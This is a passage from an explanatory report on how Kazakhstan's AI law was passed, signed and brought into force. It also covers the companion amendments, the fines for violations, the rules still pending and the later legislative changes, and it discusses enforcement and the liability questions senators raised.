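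In May she had given another reason, the lack of an agreed legal definition. By October the law had something close to one in Article 1, which defines "synthetic results" as images, video, audio or text that AI has created or altered to imitate a person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or to imitate events that never happened. This definition covers harmless parody as well as fraud, so a criminal offence would still need a narrower test.

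She added that other countries generally punish the unlawful act committed with a deepfake, such as fraud or disinformation, rather than the creation of the deepfake. The deputies had followed this approach in a separate bill. The Criminal Code already treated the use of information systems as an aggravating circumstance in fraud, but AI systems are not always information systems, so the bill would extend the provision to all objects of informatization, including AI systems.

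That would allow heavier punishment for fraud committed with AI, but it would not help someone whose reputation was ruined by a fake that defrauded nobody. Smyshlyayeva acknowledged that the deputies had so far gone no further and said they should work with the Senate on something stricter. Ashimbayev left the matter to a "second stage".

### Liability and Bektayev's reservations

Senator Sovetbek Medebayev asked who was responsible when a machine using AI caused an incident, and mentioned a Yandex robot that had blocked a government motorcade. Mun said the law did not yet cover such cases and that the ministry would propose changes to the codes.

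Smyshlyayeva was more specific. She said that for ordinary systems, the developer and the person who owned and operated the system shared responsibility according to their contracts. This partly answers the Institute of Parliamentarism's earlier complaint that the bill did not divide liability. But an injured pedestrian is not a party to those contracts and would have to claim under the Civil Code.

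Senator Ali Bektayev supported the law but raised more doubts about it than any other speaker. He said it would be difficult to establish the cause in law if a person was harmed by relying on an AI system's wrong recommendation. He also said that voluntary insurance left victims unprotected and that nobody had fully worked out standards for insurance contracts. He asked who would own and manage the rights to AI-made works that businesses used commercially, and how the developer, operator and user would divide their rights and responsibilities. The Senate's amendments removed the law's restriction to voluntary insurance but left his other legal questions open.

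He also doubted that the economy was ready. By his figures, education had digitized 81% of its data, finance 59%, energy 33%, business 13% and science only 2%. State bodies had no common format for exchanging data and kept much of it in closed systems.

His last concern was that pupils and students who relied on neural networks might lose the habit of reasoning for themselves and become a generation that consumed information without being able to interpret it. He wanted teachers to show them how to use the technology properly, and asked who would train the teachers to do this.

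Aldashev, who also urged senators to vote for the laws, worried about resources. Kazakhstan lacked engineers and programmers, and many villages had poor internet access. The country's electricity shortfall had been 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, and he expected it to reach 5 billion in 2025, just as AI increased demand for computing power.

### The Mazhilis accepts the amendments

The Mazhilis voted on the Senate's wording six days later, on 29 October, according to the Senate's list of documents for the administrative offences law. Kupbayeva reported that at the same session, deputies accepted all the Senate's amendments to the AI law and the related legislation, on the recommendation of their Committee on Economic Reform and Regional Development. The report gives no vote count. The AI law therefore needed no conciliation commission and went to Tokayev for signature.

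## Signature, companion laws and entry into force

Tokayev signed all three laws in the package on 17 November 2025, nineteen days after the Mazhilis accepted the Senate's wording. They are the AI law (No. 230-VIII), the companion amendments law (No. 231-VIII) and the administrative offences law (No. 232-VIII).

### How officials described the law

The presidential office announced that the law would recognize AI as "a tool used by humans", according to Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*. The office said owners, possessors and users were therefore responsible according to their roles. Less than four weeks earlier, Smyshlyayeva had described AI to the Senate as an entirely new entity. The law does not use the word "tool", but its duties all fall on people and organizations, which fits the office's description.

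The office was less exact about labelling when it said the law required labels on goods, works and services produced with AI. Article 21 requires only that users be told about the AI in such cases. The stricter requirement, a machine-readable mark and a warning people can perceive, applies only to synthetic results such as deepfakes, so an AI-drawn logo would normally not need such a mark.

The ministry said citizens should be told when AI influences a decision and could ask for explanations, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia's First AI Law*. The AI law gives those rights only to users of a system. Other people affected by a decision have to rely mainly on the companion amendments law.

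### Why the law took effect on 18 January 2026

Under Article 31, the law takes effect when sixty calendar days have passed after its first official publication. The publication record of the companion law, kept by the Republic of Kazakhstan (2025), lists the newspapers *Egemen Qazaqstan* and *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* of 18 November and the state's electronic database of legal acts a day later. The AI law most likely appeared in the same newspapers, since counting from 18 November gives the known start date:

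| Period | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 November 2025 | 12 | 12 |
| 1–31 December 2025 | 31 | 43 |
| 1–17 January 2026 | 17 | 60 |

The sixtieth day after publication was 17 January, so the law took effect on 18 January. If it had been published on 19 November, it would have taken effect on 19 January.

### The companion amendments law

The companion law amended eleven statutes. It also took effect on 18 January 2026, under the same sixty-day rule. One provision, however, on the national postal operator's costs of delivering cash to villages, was backdated to 1 January 2025.

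Four of the eleven statutes gained rules on AI, according to the text of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025):

- **Consumer protection:** sellers, manufacturers and contractors must inform consumers about the possible risks and safe use of products and services that contain AI components.
- **Mass media:** outlets may distribute material created with AI only if they provide the information that the AI law requires.
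- **Informatization:** developers of AI systems for e-government must take account of the AI law, and state bodies must take account of anonymization when they give the National AI Platform's operator access to confidential data.
- **Personal data:** new rules cover data collection, biometrics, automated decisions and data for the National AI Platform.

The personal data amendments partly restored the two biometric bans that deputies had removed from the AI bill. One amendment prohibits creating or expanding databases through untargeted extraction of personal data from publicly available sources. It covers all personal data, while the AI bill as introduced covered only recognition databases, but it does not mention surveillance cameras, which the bill had included. Because the AI law prohibits systems that break data protection law, a system built to gather face images indiscriminately from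 public websites would be illegal under both laws.

The rule on identifying people in public places is weaker than the original ban. Organizations may use technology to collect biometric data and identify people in these places only with their consent or to protect the constitutional order, public order, rights and freedoms, public health or morals. The police can rely directly on "public order" without needing an exception in another law. The provision does not require a court order or limit such identification to serious crimes. A shop that wanted to recognize customers for advertising would normally need their consent.

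The amendments also prohibit automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights or legitimate interests, unless the person has consented or a law allows it. Whoever processes the data must explain the procedure and its consequences, let the person object and consider the objection within three working days. The Institute of Parliamentarism had asked for a deadline. These rules also help the job applicant whom the AI law's definition of "user" leaves out.

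However, the amendments define automated processing as processing in which the data's owner, its operator and third parties take no part. An employer could therefore argue that the rules do not apply if a recruiter briefly approves each ranking an AI system produces.

The operator of the National AI Platform must anonymize personal data unless the body supplying it has already done so. This gives legal force to an assurance that deputies heard in May. The operator could still receive some identifiable data before anonymizing it.

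The other seven statutes have little to do with AI. The best-known change concerns unsecured digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. Previously these could circulate only within the Astana International Financial Centre, a financial zone with its own commercial law. The companion law allowed them to circulate elsewhere in Kazakhstan, but anyone organizing this still needs a licence or permission under the centre's law or national law. Other provisions require retailers to scan marked goods at the till. The law also replaces indefinite licences for some information security work with licences lasting three or five years.

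### The administrative offences law

The third law added Article 641-1, on violations of AI legislation, to the Code of Administrative Offences. The Senate's list of documents gives the law's signature date but no start date. The fines probably took effect with the AI law on 18 January, since QazMonitor's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Lack of AI Content Labeling* (2026) reported their introduction four days earlier. They could hardly have applied sooner, because the offences are failures to meet duties in the AI law.

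EY describes two offences that owners or possessors of AI systems can commit. The first is failing to inform users about synthetic results that may mislead them. The second is failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system, if this harms people's health or well-being, leads to the creation or spread of prohibited or false information, or causes discrimination, human rights violations or other harm. The second offence applies only if the conduct is not a crime.

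The fines are set in monthly calculation indices (MCI), a unit whose value the state sets each year. Ulitin, in *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the amounts at the 2026 rate of 4,325 tenge:

| Offender | First violation | Repeated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 MCI (64,875 tenge) | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) |
| Small business or non-profit | 20 MCI (86,500 tenge) | 50 MCI (216,250 tenge) |
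| Medium-sized business | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) | 70 MCI (302,750 tenge) |
| Large business | 100 MCI (432,500 tenge) | 200 MCI (865,000 tenge) |

A violation counts as repeated if it occurs within a year. EY converts the largest fine to about $1,700. The fines for first violations are essentially those Smyshlyayeva described in May. At the 2025 rate of 3,932 tenge per MCI, 15 and 100 MCI almost exactly match the lowest and highest amounts she gave, so the later increase in tenge comes from a rise in the index, not a decision to punish violations more heavily.

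Ulitin's summary makes the article look broader than it is by extending the first offence to "AI owners or users" and omitting that the second concerns high-risk systems. EY's version fits the AI law better because Article 21 makes owners and possessors responsible for informing users about synthetic results.

This matters for deepfakes, which had worried senators in October. Someone who makes a deepfake with a company's online generator is normally a user of the system. On EY's reading, Article 641-1 would penalize the company for failing to inform users, but not the person who made the deepfake. That person could still be prosecuted for fraud or another existing offence.

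The Institute of Parliamentarism had objected to the words "prohibited information" in the draft of Article 641-1. According to EY's summary, the enacted offence still covers "prohibited or false information". The AI law does not define the disputed term, so an owner would have to look through other legislation to find out which information is prohibited. The offence also requires a failure to manage the risks of a high-risk system, which makes it narrower than a general ban on such information.

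### Rules the ministry still had to write

Several parts of the AI law depend on further rules. The law requires the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development to:

- list the documents that owners and possessors must keep;
- approve criteria for what counts as an AI system;
- decide how state bodies compile and publish lists of trusted high-risk systems;
- set the procedure for machine-readable forms;
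- regulate services and access to computing power on the National AI Platform, including who gets priority.

The Government must also choose the platform's operator and approve a list of priority sectors.

It is not clear which of these rules the ministry had issued by December 2026, but there is weak evidence that some were late. In *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, written as of 23 June, Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), two lawyers at the firm Aequitas, argued that the amount of documentation should depend on a system's possible impact. They cited no ministry list, though they may have left one out.

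The ministry has issued orders in related areas. One, dated 25 June, governs third parties' access to people's digital records. EY's *New Rules on Third-Party Access to Digital Records* (2026) identifies the Digital Code as the order's legal basis, so the order does not implement the AI law.

The rules on machine-readable forms are probably the most urgent. Owners and possessors need these rules to learn how to mark synthetic results, and authors need them to learn how to forbid the use of their works for training. The provisions on marking and on refusal have both applied since January. Without a common procedure, a developer's software could fail to recognize an author's published refusal, and the author and developer could then dispute whether it counted.

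### The Digital Code and later amendments

In October 2025, Tokayev said parliament should not rush to adopt the Digital Code, according to Kupbayeva's *Kazakhstan signs Digital Code*. He signed it on 9 January 2026 as No. 255-VIII, nine days before the AI law took effect. El.kz's *Kazakhstan introduces Digital Code* (2026) reports that the ministry presented the Code as a unified approach to digital technology, including the introduction of AI. The Code also covers digital data, digital identity, platforms and state digital services, according to Astana Hub.

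The Institute of Parliamentarism had wanted the AI rules in the Code or another general act, but parliament kept a separate AI law. Neither the Code nor the amending law that Tokayev signed on the same day, No. 256-VIII, on digitalization, transport and entrepreneurship, seems to have changed the AI law's wording. When checked in July 2026, the official Russian text published by the Republic of Kazakhstan contained no note of a January amendment. According to the Senate's list of documents, the Mazhilis had passed No. 256-VIII on 3 December and voted on it again on 29 December, after the Senate had considered it.

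That text does note changes under a later law, No. 326-VIII of 24 June 2026. It had started as a bill on road safety and driver training. By the time the Mazhilis passed it on 28 May, its title also covered personal data and advanced transport technology, as the Senate's record shows. It amended five provisions of the AI law:

- Article 1(5), the definition of an AI system as an object of informatization;
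- Article 13(1)(6), on the criteria for what counts as an AI system;
- Article 17(1), on risk levels;
- Article 20(1), on audit rules;
- Article 28(1), on state support.

The notes do not include the new wording. All five provisions use terms from the older law on informatization or refer to its rules, so parliament was probably adapting them to the Digital Code. If so, the changes may be mostly to terminology, although a new definition of an AI system could affect which products the law covers. The notes show no change to the list of prohibited functions or to Article 17(2), which leaves highly autonomous systems to special laws.

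The amendments were to take effect sixty calendar days after publication. Most of the amending law's personal data provisions were due to start on 25 August, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), and the changes to the AI law should have started then too. On that day, the Republic of Kazakhstan's database still marked these changes as forthcoming, perhaps because officials had not yet updated it.

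### Enforcement

There is no clear record of a fine or judgment under the AI law. Khamidullina and Greshnikov wrote in June that courts had a well-developed practice on personal data breaches, "unlike judicial practice concerning artificial intelligence", and cited no case under Article 641-1. Five months was a short time for disputes to reach the courts, and small administrative fines might go unpublicized, so the lack of reported cases does not prove that officials took no action.

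Khamidullina and Greshnikov considered the fines insignificant for medium-sized and large businesses and thought reputational damage could cost a company more. They also expected compensation claims to be difficult. The law does not define developers, distributors or integrators, and the Civil Code has no special rules on harm caused by autonomous systems. A claimant would generally have to prove an unlawful act, fault and a direct causal link. The lawyers thought it "virtually impossible" to prove the fault of a particular programmer or owner when the harm came from complex machine learning.

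They gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan because its AI system used incorrect or discriminatory data. The customer may challenge the refusal, but a court might have to examine how the supplier trained the model and whether the bank could check its results. Responsibility could then fall on the bank, the supplier or both. Their analysis supports Bektayev's warning in the Senate that causation would be hard to prove.

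### The Kurultai

The Kurultai has replaced the parliament that passed the AI law. Digital Minister Zhaslan Madiyev told a meeting that citizens had adopted a new constitution in 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*. On 1 July, the Government discussed Tokayev's instructions on the constitution's entry into force, as reported in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *К заседанию Правительства Республики Казахстан от 1 июля 2026 г* (2026).

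The AI law remains in force, but any further changes must now go through the Kurultai, which has no second chamber to return a text with new wording. Such changes would include compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, which Vice-Minister Mun had said the ministry was considering.

On 25 November 2026, the Kurultai approved a bill on AI in healthcare in first reading. The new parliament could use the bill to answer Beisenbaev's question about liability for medical errors, which Smyshlyayeva had left to later industry-specific rules.
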